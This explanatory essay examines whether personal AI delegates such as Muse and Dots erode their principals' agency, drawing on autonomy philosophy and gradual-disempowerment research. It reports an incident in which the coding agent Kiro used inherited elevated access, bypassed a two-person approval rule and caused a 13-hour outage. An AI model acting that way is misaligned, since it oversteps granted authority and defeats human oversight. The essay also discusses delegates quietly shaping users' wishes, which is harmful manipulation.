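# Do personal AI delegates preserve or hollow out the agency of the people they serve?

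## What a personal AI delegate is and why agency is in question

A personal AI delegate is an AI agent that decides and acts for one person, called its principal, across many areas of life, including money, work, health, correspondence and politics. Social scientists have long studied "principal-agent" problems between people, in which a broker, an estate agent or an elected official acts for someone else and may know more than that person does, or want something different. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, apply this idea to AI, with the human as the principal and the software exercising authority the human has given it.

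People usually worry that human agents will serve themselves or misread their instructions. An AI delegate could also weaken a person's agency, even if it were perfectly loyal and very good at its job. Agency here means the capacity to form aims, choose among options one understands, and change what happens by choosing. Philosophical accounts of autonomy include further conditions, but differ on which ones. Someone with a far more capable agent might get more of what they want than anyone before them, yet do very little of the choosing.

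How much the principal still chooses depends on whether the delegate advises, executes or decides. A delegate that advises supplies facts, options or a recommendation, and the principal picks. A delegate that executes carries out a choice the principal has already made, such as booking a seat on the 9:40 train. A delegate that decides chooses among options that differ in ways the principal would care about, and the principal learns of the choice later or not at all.

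In practice, the boundaries are not sharp. "Get me a train on Friday" sounds like an order to execute, but somebody still has to weigh the fare against an early start. A delegate that only gives advice can also end up making the decisions. If its recommendations are so good that its principal accepts every one, the principal may stop reading them and eventually reach a point where they would approve anything the delegate put forward. To an observer, this rubber-stamping looks the same as a person making decisions.

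### The proposal to give everyone a representative

The case for universal delegates grew out of a fear that people will end up with no influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which keeps them tied to what people want even when nobody is steering. The paper suggests that this need is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen it absent. The closest thing to a precedent is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes and so has less reason to care about its citizens.

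AI that does most work better than people would remove the need for human labor. People could then lose influence without any AI rebelling. Firms that kept close human oversight would lose ground to firms that didn't, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. Wages would no longer be households' main source of income. Governments would rely on AI profits for revenue and depend less on the people they govern. Each loss would make the next one harder to resist, because economic power brings political and cultural influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

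They describe a harsher and a milder version of disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper. Under relative disempowerment, they stay comfortable, perhaps more comfortable than now, while their share of influence shrinks. In the political form of relative disempowerment, elections continue and politicians still formally make the decisions, but they rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law already is. A personal AI delegate raises the same problem for one person.

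The paper still includes delegates among its remedies, which fall into four groups: measuring the loss of human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening human influence, and researching how whole systems of people and machines could stay aligned with human interests. The authors expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because those who accept them lose wealth and power to those who don't. To strengthen human influence, they recommend "AI delegates who can advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" and who could also keep up with the competition that is pushing humans out. Delegates are attractive because they work with competitive pressure instead of having to hold it back, as a ban does.

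Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts much more weight on the idea. He thinks aligned representatives would mostly resolve the problem if they helped people use the power they already have effectively. Such representatives would keep people from losing that power, through ignorance or slowness, to parties with better advice, but they would not give people new power. Greenblatt also doubts that gradual disempowerment would leave all humans powerless, though he finds it quite plausible that power would concentrate in a smaller group. He worries more about AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary technical sense.

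To find where he disagreed with the paper's authors, Greenblatt asked whether they doubted that everyone would ever get a loyal AI, or thought people would lose out even if everyone had one and kept control of their own assets. One author said it was more the second. The author thought that even fully aligned representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour, but was not certain, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Suppose several local governments are in an arms race and each has a superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also race to make binding threats before the others can, while the governments with weaker diplomats refuse every complicated deal for fear of what they have missed.

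The same author offered an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of them have human advocates who earnestly take their side and see the danger coming. But looking after monkeys sometimes keeps the advocates from making wealth as freely as other humans, so they shrink to a small constituency while companies and the government bid ever more for the land. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The story illustrates bargaining power well, but it also bears on agency. Even if the advocates had won every case and saved the forest, the monkeys would not have made any of the decisions.

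Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, returned to the subject in a post titled *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He thinks representatives help at the margin, and he would rather people had them than not, but he has two deep doubts. The first is that states and corporations will have representatives too, and can pay for more computing power. A single person can sometimes outsmart a company today because the company also relies on human brains, but someone with a cheap model would have no such hope against a corporate model with a huge budget. A company can also build its agents to work together, which may be hard for millions of personal agents serving people with different aims. Kulveit's best guess is that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. His second doubt, which he only sketches, is that economic remedies of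 this kind ignore where human preferences come from.

One reader of Kulveit's post proposed addressing unequal power by having the government run the whole system, assign every citizen an equally powerful representative, and let the representatives debate under fixed rules in a legislature the size of the population. This would put rich and poor on equal terms, but it would also reduce the citizen's part in politics to adjusting the representative's values and waiting for the result. Kulveit's doubt about rival representatives concerns the balance between one principal and another, and a better distribution of computing power might settle it. The relationship between a principal and their own delegate is a separate issue. His remark about the origin of preferences comes closer to that issue, because a delegate that talks with someone every day is in a good position to shape the wishes it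 serves.

### The agents people use now

Meta launched Muse, one of the early personal AI delegates, in the United States on 8 September 2026. A user names a goal, and Muse draws up a plan and then "advances the work on its own" (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for the user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also remembers details the user mentioned once and uses them to make suggestions nobody asked for, such as turning a saved recipe video into a shopping list. Users can set how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

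Muse stops for approval before sensitive steps such as sending an email or buying something. When Muse suggests an action, a second program called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta also keeps a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, which users can view. Meta executives told Axios that they did not want Muse to ask about every small action, because people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. Lower-risk tasks therefore go ahead once the user has authorised them.

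CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first six weeks. That suggests a lot of interest, but it is weaker evidence of delegation, because people can open an account without letting the agent handle their correspondence.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. The user gives a Dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines "what it can do on its own" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Each Dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and at launch plugins let it work with over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). Personal accounts at first needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Ortiz two reasons for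 the limited release. The agents need a great deal of computing power, and a small release would help the company and its users learn how people use them (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). At the end of October Dots began texting some users unprompted, with updates that might be relevant. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. US subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and Dots will soon have their own email addresses (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026).

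In one use advertised in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user's only part is to approve the request. The Dot noticed the lower price, judged that it was worth pursuing and worked out how to pursue it before the user knew there was anything to decide. Few people would object to this for a television, but the same sequence is less obviously harmless when the decision is about a job or a marriage.

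Muse and Dots mostly carry out tasks, with some advice and small decisions, so they are not yet full delegates. The companies want them to take on more. Vishal Shah, who runs AI products at Meta, said in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* that users "just have to get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August of an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" in every facet of life.

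There are good reasons to be cautious about using these agents. The security specialist Hed Kovetz told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but trusts neither product with his email, bank details or health records, since outsiders could exploit the agents and the agents could exceed their instructions. Commercial incentives might also bias their advice. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale. Engineers and lawmakers can work on both problems. The question about agency is hardest if they succeed and the delegate is secure, competent and loyal to its principal alone, because nobody could then be blamed for a loss of agency.

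### Rosa's delegate

Rosa is a fictional principal living a few years from now, with a delegate of this kind. It handles her letters, savings and medical appointments better than she did. One morning it proposes that she move to the city where her ailing father lives. His letters, which the delegate reads, have become short and confused. It has worked out that her savings will cover the move and found a clinic there that can take over her treatment. It gives its reasons on one page and asks for her approval. Rosa reads the page, finds nothing wrong with it, and says yes.

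Has she decided to move? The scene as told fits two very different stories. In one, Rosa has been uneasy about her father for months. She asks the delegate what it left out, rings her father, argues, and could have said no and lived with that. In the other, she would have said yes just as readily to a page recommending that she stay where she is and pay for a nurse. She ends up in the same flat in both, and perhaps equally happy there, so neither the outcome nor her satisfaction with it can tell the stories apart. The difference lies in how she came to say yes, and things could go well or badly for her at several points along the way:

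- Rosa handed over the letters, the savings and the appointments separately, each time for a good reason. She may have wanted the whole arrangement, or she may never have faced it as one choice.
- She can refuse the proposal, or dismiss the delegate, only if she can still run her own affairs. Skills fade, and banks and clinics may come to expect software on the other end.
- The delegate may be able to wait while she thinks it over. If other people's delegates take flats within seconds, waiting has a price, and she may have to let it act first.
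- Everything Rosa knows about the move comes from one page. Her father could come to live with her instead, and if the page omits that option she may not think of it.
- Daily conversation with the delegate may have helped her to find out what she cares about. It may also have turned her into someone who wants to move.
- The proposal may rest on a forecast of what she would want after long and careful thought. She might recognise that wish as her own, or it might strike her as a stranger's.
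- She may come to think of the delegate as part of her own mind, as some people think of their diaries. If she is right, its decision is hers already. If she is wrong, she has a comforting description of having been replaced.
- With her eyes open, she may conclude that the delegate judges such things better than she does and leave the matter to it. People do this with doctors, though seldom for everything at once.
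- Its designers could have made it show her the alternatives, ask for her view before giving its own, or leave certain decisions to her however long she takes. They could also have trained it to care whether she keeps the ability to choose.

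## What it takes to remain the author of one's life

A philosopher would ask whether Rosa was autonomous, meaning self-governing, to find out whether her yes was really her decision. When a region claims autonomy, its people deny that outsiders have any right to make its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* treats a person's claim to run some part of her own life in the same way. Rosa's case fits this picture badly, because her delegate has only the authority over her that she gave it.

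According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant wanted the will to find its own guiding principles instead of taking them from political leaders, pastors or society. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he described how comfortable it is to rely on others instead. If he has a book to understand things for him, a pastor to be his conscience and a doctor to choose his diet, he needn't make any effort, so long as he can pay. He blamed this dependence on laziness and cowardice. Rosa may be neither lazy nor cowardly, and may have correctly noticed that the delegate is better at these things than she is. Later philosophers give more precise accounts of what she stands to lose, but they disagree.

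### Options, abilities and independence

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, made the image of authorship central to his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, quotes his description of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". The authorship is only partial because people don't choose their parents or when they are born.

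Raz uses "autonomy" for both the capacity to shape one's life through one's choices and the achievement of having done so. He thinks the capacity is valuable only because using it is. This is a problem for the common defence of delegates that Rosa could always take charge again if she wanted to, because if she never does, she has the capacity without the achievement.

The capacity for autonomy depends on mental abilities (reasoning competently, planning, some self-awareness), an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz explains "adequate" with two characters who are not autonomous. The Man in the Pit has plenty of choices, but all of them are trivial. The Hounded Woman can think only about how to stay alive. Before she had a delegate, Rosa was a little like the Hounded Woman, with bills to pay, a treatment to keep up and savings that might not last.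 The delegate took that pressure away, but it could also leave her like the Man in the Pit, though more comfortable, if she chooses the curtains and the restaurant while it chooses the city. Raz also wants options varied enough for people to use the capacities they have an inborn drive to use, such as imagination. A delegate that does all of Rosa's hard thinking leaves her fewer chances to use some of those capacities, though it also gives her time to learn the cello.

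Burra reports that for Raz, autonomy has value only in the pursuit of good things, so losing the option to do wrong is no real loss. Suppose the delegate didn't show Rosa the option of staying put and letting her father manage alone, because she would be ashamed of it. Raz would see little harm in that. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds his claim too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range of options. Wall's view seems better for Rosa, since caring for her father would be her own doing partly because she could have walked away.

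Independence is the hardest of Raz's conditions to apply. Manipulation can invade someone's autonomy without removing any options. The source of a restriction also matters. A driver has the same choices whether a landslide blocks the road or a neighbour blocks it on purpose, but for Raz only the neighbour necessarily invades her autonomy. A loyal delegate differs from both because it deliberately arranges Rosa's options throughout the day, but does so for her sake and at her request.

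### Wishes one stands behind

Raz's conditions mostly concern Rosa's circumstances. Harry Frankfurt, in a 1971 essay reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), looked at how a person relates to her own desires. People want things, but they also want to have some desires and be rid of others. Frankfurt was most interested in a person's wish for a particular desire to be the one she acts on, which he called a second-order volition.

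Frankfurt compares three drug addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving and always fights it in vain, helpless against the force that moves him. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. The third is delighted with his craving and would revive it if it faded. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, since he would act on the craving whatever he wanted, but holds that he still takes the drug freely, because he wants this desire to move him.

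If Rosa has lain awake wishing that her worry about her father counted for more than her attachment to her flat, her yes expresses a wish she stands behind. If she would have signed either page, she has taken no side, and on this question she is close to a wanton. If she loves approving things and stops herself whenever she starts to second-guess the delegate, she resembles the happy addict, and Frankfurt would have to say that she acts freely every time she taps the button, which many people will find hard to accept.

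Gary Watson pointed out two weaknesses in Frankfurt's account. First, the citizens in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them to enjoy their place in it, might have perfectly good second-order volitions. Second, a desire about a desire is still a desire, so if the craving has no special claim to represent the real addict, it's unclear why his wish to be rid of it should have one.

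Watson preferred to distinguish what people want from what they value, and he used decision theory to illustrate the distinction. A decision theorist evaluates each action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In a picture that goes back to David Hume, people use reason for this arithmetic and get the values from desire. In Plato's picture, they also use reason to work out what the values should be. Rosa can hand over the arithmetic and keep everything that makes the choice hers if Hume is right, but if Plato is right, weighing her father's company against her career is itself a use of her reason, and she gives some of that up when the delegate does it.

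The political philosopher John Christman tried to handle cases like *Brave New World* by looking at the history of a desire. In a 1991 paper he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. He also required that her reflection be free of self-deception and of influences that stop people from thinking clearly. In later work he considered whether she would feel alienated from the desire once she knew where it came from.

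Suppose Rosa reads the transcripts of her last six months with the delegate and sees that it brought up her father's letters more often than she would have thought of them herself. She might be grateful that it reminded her of something she cares about, or she might feel handled. Christman's proposal is useful because Rosa can check which reaction she has. But if the same conversations shaped her sense of what counts as being handled, a calm reaction is weak evidence that she wasn't. She could feel no unease while making a value judgment that isn't her own, which is one form of what AI researchers call situational disempowerment. Christman's "would not have resisted" condition also makes ownership depend on a reaction Rosa may never have had, much as ideal-adviser theories make her good depend on what a better-informed Rosa would want for her.

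### Plans and other people

A desire can be Rosa's own and still pass within days. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, therefore focuses on plans. People settle on something now, leave the details for later, and don't reconsider it every day. A plan to spend May in Lisbon rules out a course in London that month and requires finding a flight. Bratman extends the idea to policies about what to treat as a reason, such as never letting money determine where one lives. He considers a person self-governing when policies like these fit together and guide her thinking over the years.

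On Bratman's account, plans are incomplete on purpose, so Rosa loses nothing when software fills in the clinic and the lease. It matters more whether she already planned to be near her father or first saw that plan on the delegate's page. Bratman's account also shows a risk that the other accounts leave out. People stick to plans partly because reconsidering is tiring, but a delegate doesn't get tired. If it worked out afresh every night what would suit Rosa best, it might satisfy more of her desires but leave her with no settled course.

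The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that autonomy has traditionally suggested independence and a certain individualism. Defenders of relational accounts, many of them feminist philosophers, reply that people learn from others how to choose and continue to need others in order to do so. Raz partly agrees, because some of the options he cares about exist only because a society recognises them. As Burra explains, regularly designing buildings does not by itself make someone an architect, and living together does not by itself make a couple married.

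None of this counts against having help. Disabled people who campaigned for independent living argued that a person who directs her assistants runs her own life, even if she can't get dressed alone. Rosa may say the same about her delegate. Relational philosophers worry more about whether Rosa still sees herself as entitled to give directions. Paul Benson imagines a woman whose husband sincerely tells her that she is losing her mind. She has good reason to believe him, since he is a respected doctor and his claim fits the medicine of the day. She can still reason, and she may even approve of how she came to her belief, but she no longer thinks she is fit to decide anything.

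The doctor is wrong about his wife, but Rosa's delegate needn't tell her anything false, because it is better than she is at nearly everything it does for her. True beliefs alone could leave her as unsure of herself as the doctor's wife. Benson would see that as a loss of autonomy. A critic could answer that Rosa has simply learned her limits, as people do when they stop cutting their own hair.

Marina Oshana, another relational philosopher, thinks autonomy requires actual control over one's life as well as the right attitudes. In her view, someone who lives contentedly at another's discretion isn't autonomous, even if she entered the arrangement freely, so Rosa would need the power to overrule and dismiss her delegate, whether or not she ever wanted to use it.

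### When delegating is itself a choice

Rosa chose to have a delegate before she approved the move. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) study second-order decisions like this one, which are decisions about how to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. For example, an ex-smoker bans even a single cigarette, a couple unsure about marriage live together first, and a busy shopper grabs any toothpaste. Other people delegate, either by asking only for advice, by handing over full authority, or by doing something in between.

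Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest that, as a rough rule, rational people minimise the combined burden of deciding and of mistakes. The burden of deciding includes time, money, anxiety, boredom and guilt. Strategies differ in who does the thinking and when. Someone who makes a rule thinks hard beforehand and very little afterwards, while someone who delegates may do little thinking at either point because the delegate does it.

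Sunstein (2014) uses this in *Choosing Not to Choose* to defend people who would rather not decide. Many want an institution they trust to handle their health or retirement plans, and some would pay for it. They know that their attention is limited and that they may be ignorant or biased. Sunstein counts it as a form of paternalism to insist that these people choose for themselves, because doing so overrides their choice not to. In Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default*, he adds that demands for decisions use up mental bandwidth, which is itself an intrusion on autonomy. So a designer who made Rosa deliberate over every dental appointment to protect her agency might be reducing it.

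This defence becomes very strong when the delegate is superhuman. Let *D* be the burden of deciding and *E* the expected harm from mistakes. Rosa should delegate whenever *D* + *E* is lower with the delegate than without it. A loyal, competent and nearly free delegate brings both terms close to zero in almost every area, so by this rule she should delegate almost everything. The usual objections to delegating have little force here. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit warn that human delegates can be slow or unreliable, and that it may be unfair to impose on a friend or spouse.

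They also warn that delegating can be an abdication of responsibility, as when one parent leaves a child's drinking problem entirely to the other. They object partly because the other parent shouldn't have to carry the burden alone. Software doesn't suffer from the burden in the same way, but many people would still think less of a parent who left the problem to an app, even an excellent one. Whether that judgment is right depends on whether deciding has value apart from its results.

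The sum can easily leave out the learning a person loses by delegating. Sunstein argues that people learn and develop their own preferences by choosing, which can be a reason against letting someone else choose. When he asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a company uses data about past choices to predict what a customer will want, most preferred to choose for themselves. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives a more general reason why acting matters for learning. An agent acts on its expectations and corrects its picture of the world when the results differ. If the delegate does the acting, it also receives most of the corrections. A miserable trial week in her father's city might teach Rosa something about herself that neither she nor the delegate could have predicted.

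The claim that delegation is an exercise of autonomy is strongest when the grant of authority is limited, revocable and informed, and it weakens quickly without those features. If Rosa tells the delegate to do whatever it thinks best, in everything, she is making a choice, but one that contains almost no information about what she wants. Two people with opposite tastes could give the same instruction and get quite different lives, entirely because of how the delegate interpreted them. A nun who vows obedience also makes a sweeping choice, and many would say that she is still the author of her life, but she knows the rule she is accepting and has usually lived under it for years before her final vows.

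An irrevocable grant is worse. John Stuart Mill argued that selling oneself into slavery destroys the freedom that justifies letting people make their own bargains. If Rosa signed away the power to dismiss her delegate, she would be using her autonomy once to bind herself permanently, even if she later had new reasons to object. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that the person who delegates may keep the power to end the arrangement, and that the delegate's knowledge of this may be enough to prevent mistakes.

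Rosa also made a grant that she doesn't understand. She ticked a box marked "health" with appointment reminders in mind, but it also covered whether to continue her treatment. In a footnote, Frankfurt describes a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, without knowing what that is, and notes that the man needn't have the hero's desire himself. Similarly, Rosa can sincerely want whatever the delegate decides about her treatment without having any wish to stop taking it.

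Sometimes a person never makes a second-order decision at all. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say people don't generally make such decisions self-consciously, and think this is often fortunate. It is harmless when the choice is which toothpaste to buy. But if Rosa never considered how much of her life to hand over, nobody can defend the result by saying she chose it.

### Having influence and feeling in charge

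Rosa may also be wrong about how much she still decides. She has influence if what happens depends on what she wants or does, and the capacity for influence if she could change what happens by trying. Feeling in charge is separate from both. The three usually occur together, so people take one as a sign of the others, but each can exist alone.

When doctors follow an unconscious patient's written instructions, her wishes determine what happens to her, although she can do nothing and feels nothing. Rosa would be in a similar position if her delegate turned down a flat because of a forgotten remark she made years ago about traffic noise, and another tenant then took the flat.

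Now suppose her new lease has a fourteen-day cancellation period and she could still get out of it with one message, but she believes the matter is closed. She feels powerless, and her doubts have no effect on where she will live. It's fair to object that she hardly has the power to cancel if she doesn't know about it.

The feeling of control is the part of authorship that is easiest to produce without the others. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Those who had picked their own ticket asked an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who were handed one by the seller asked $1.96, although picking did not improve the chances of winning. Frankfurt adds that someone can lose the freedom to act without noticing and go on forming intentions as before. This would happen to Rosa if she approved a flat that the delegate had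 taken an hour earlier.

A survey showing that users feel in control of their agents is therefore weak evidence that those users are in control. Approval rates are no better, because they include actions that users approved without considering them.

### Four tests

These accounts support four questions that anyone can ask about a delegated decision or the whole arrangement, even though the accounts won't merge into one theory.

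1. Would a different wish have led to a different outcome? Raz's author has a life that could have gone another way because of what she chose.
2. Does the principal understand what is at stake? Without this, she can't plan or compare her options, and her consent to the delegation may cover things she never thought about.
3. Are the wishes her own? At a minimum, she should stand behind them, as Frankfurt requires, and not disown them on learning how they arose, as Christman requires.
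4. Can she take the decision back? Oshana's demand for actual control and Mill's objection to slavery both point here, and so does the ordinary fact that people change their minds.

Rosa's wishes can affect the outcome in two ways. She can read the page and refuse, or the delegate can notice that she would hate to move and never suggest it. If she approves every proposal without considering it, her own judgment no longer affects the outcome, but the delegate may still follow her wishes closely. A dog influences its dinner in much the same way when a devoted owner notices what it likes. So if a different wish would have led to a different outcome, that may show only that Rosa is well served. The other questions are needed to find out whether she is also the author of her life.

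Understanding doesn't require expertise. A patient can consent to an operation she couldn't perform if she knows what she may gain or lose and what her alternatives are. An irreversible choice shouldn't automatically count as a failure either, since having a child is irreversible and few choices are more a person's own. We should judge acts that nobody can undo by whether Rosa could have stopped the delegate in time, and the delegate's general authority by whether she can withdraw it and manage afterwards.

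The answers come in degrees and can differ from one another. Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of separate capacities, including planning and learning, rather than ranking every agent on a single scale. A principal's position is similar. The Rosa who rang her father and argued with the delegate understands the move and would have stayed if she had wanted to. How easily she can go back depends on her lease and who is living in her old flat. It is harder to tell whether the wish to move was her own, and that may depend on what she and the delegate talked about in the months before.

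## How delegation grows one decision at a time

Rosa first let her delegate book a dental check-up, and it found a time that suited her. After a few more bookings went well, she let it arrange any routine appointment and order her prescriptions. It still asked for her approval several times a week, so she made a rule that it could go ahead with anything medical under $100 without asking. Then the company behind the delegate released a new version with most permissions already switched on, and she left them that way. By the morning she read the page about her father, she hadn't arranged any treatment herself for two years, and she couldn't have said when she had stopped.

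This is the delegation ratchet: delegation tends to grow in small steps that people seldom reverse. Rosa tried her delegate on a small task, it succeeded, and she then gave it a wider permission, a standing rule and a new default. No step took her more than a minute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a society-wide version called "accumulated delegation", in which people and institutions hand over consequential decisions because automated systems seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals.

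Shopping agents are still near the start of this sequence. A Dot's user must pass a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the eventual goal is to give the agents more control. For other actions, users can already set their preferences as standing rules through a feature called Custom Rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

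### Why each step can be rational

Rosa may have had good reasons at every stage. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a person should hand a decision to an agent whose abilities and aims she isn't sure of. It considers the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its values (how closely its aims match hers) and its reach (which problems and options it can access).

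For a limited grant of authority, the test compares averages. Rosa considers the decisions likely to come up in some area, such as medical bookings, and estimates what wrong choices would cost her. She should delegate if

*L*(delegate) ≤ *L*(self),

where *L* is the expected cost of wrong choices. The delegate can make some mistakes she wouldn't have made and still pass.

One of their examples shows how accuracy and values trade off. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to cost her 5, pay her 3 or pay her 8. She knows nothing more, so she opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob can first look in another box, which rules out one of the three amounts, but he is equally likely to be keener on opening boxes than she is or more reluctant. Alice would average about 1.92 with Bob in charge, so she should decide for herself. If Bob wanted exactly what she wants, the same look would raise her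 average to about 2.33, so even a small advantage in information would be enough reason to let him decide.

Greater reach can be reason enough to delegate, even when accuracy and values are equal. In another example, Alice can reach three boxes, while Bob can reach those three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and aims, but her average gain per box is about 0.67 and his is 1.9. Rosa's delegate has this kind of advantage if it can follow every flat listing in a city. Many of the decisions it makes for her would never have come up without it, so in delegating those she isn't giving up anything she used to do. Herrmann and colleagues note that greater reach can also make things worse if it exposes the agent to worse problems.

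The standard for handing over every decision is much stricter. A principal who would let the agent take any decision must have what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect the same. If Rosa learns that the agent expects a flat to suit her at 7 out of 10 or better, she must expect that too. The same applies to every other forecast. If the agent's values might also differ from hers, she must come to share its preferences between actions once she learns its beliefs and aims. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation needs near-perfect alignment, but that delegation in a particular context can be rational with much less.

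The stricter standard depends on what Rosa has reason to believe about the delegate, so she couldn't have met it on the day she booked the dentist, however loyal the delegate really was. But she never had to, because she met the easier standard many times, in one area after another, until she had delegated almost everything.

Experience can justify some of this. The paper suggests treating delegation as a repeated gamble in which the principal sometimes decides for herself, sometimes lets the agent decide, and shifts towards whichever gives better results. In preliminary simulations, this method converged on the best policy. The paper also warns that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Rosa can recover from a badly timed dental appointment and learn from it, but she can't keep repeating a move to her father's city to see how often the delegate is right. If she trusts it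 with the move because it was good at appointments, she is relying on a record of much easier decisions.

### How good steps can add up to a bad result

A defender of the ratchet could reply that if every step lowers the expected harm from mistakes, all the steps together must lower it too. That is true if the steps don't affect one another and the calculation includes everything Rosa cares about, but either condition can fail.

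Suppose Rosa makes a hundred kinds of decision, and handing over each kind is worth 1 to her in saved trouble. Broadly running her own life is worth 150 to her, but no single kind of decision determines whether she does. If she hands over all of them, she gains 1 at nearly every step but ends up 50 worse off. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar case in 1990. A man wears a device that can deliver electric current at a thousand settings, each too close to the last for him to feel the difference. Every week he may go up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back down. Each increase seems worth the money, but he ends up in such agony that he would gladly return all of it to go back to zero.

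Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step would always look attractive. Rosa could similarly decide at the outset that she will always choose where she lives and who treats her. Such a rule is hard to keep because on any given day the exception the delegate offers really is a good one.

The steps also affect one another. Rosa handed over her letters, savings and appointments separately, but the delegate needed all three to plan the move. She had never considered giving it the job of working out where she should live.

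Old permissions can also carry over into situations nobody anticipated. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported failures involving AI agents and found 44 in which authority given for one purpose had spread to others. In one, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business had elevated access for their own job. A coding agent called Kiro inherited that access when it was assigned to fix a bug, and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. It then took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Because the sample includes only reported failures, it can't establish how often this happens.

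Every comparison also pits the delegate against Rosa as she is now, and earlier steps have changed her. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a mathematical model of this. A learner gives a share *p* of her tasks to an AI, and the share changes according to recent results:

rate of change of *p* = *κp*(1 − *p*) × (her loss − the AI's loss).

"Loss" here means how far someone's work falls short of perfect. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does and less when she does better, and *κ* sets how quickly she adjusts. Her skill grows on tasks she does herself and fades on tasks she delegates.

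If she fixed the share of work she delegates in advance, her skill would settle at a single level. If she adjusts it according to results, she ends up either working expertly on her own or delegating everything and having lost her skill. Two people who start out almost alike can finish at opposite extremes, and with a better AI, more starting points lead to full delegation. Huang and Vishnoi built the model to show the general pattern and did not fit it to data about real people.

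In their model, the person who delegates everything eventually gets worse results than she would have without AI, because with enough practice she would have overtaken it. Rosa would never overtake a superhuman delegate, so she might gradually come to delegate everything without a drop in results as a warning sign.

Ending up somewhere she wouldn't have agreed to at the start doesn't necessarily mean Rosa has gone wrong. Plenty of happy parents would have refused their present lives at twenty. But they usually know roughly when they took the decisive steps, and Rosa may not be able to find any. It would be fairer to ask whether she would choose the whole arrangement now if someone described it to her all at once, though two years with the delegate may have influenced her answer.

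### Defaults and the pull of the existing arrangement

People tend to keep the arrangement they already have, a habit the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988. In their experiments, people were more likely to choose an option when the question presented it as the status quo. A default takes effect when a person does nothing, so people with this habit tend to keep it.

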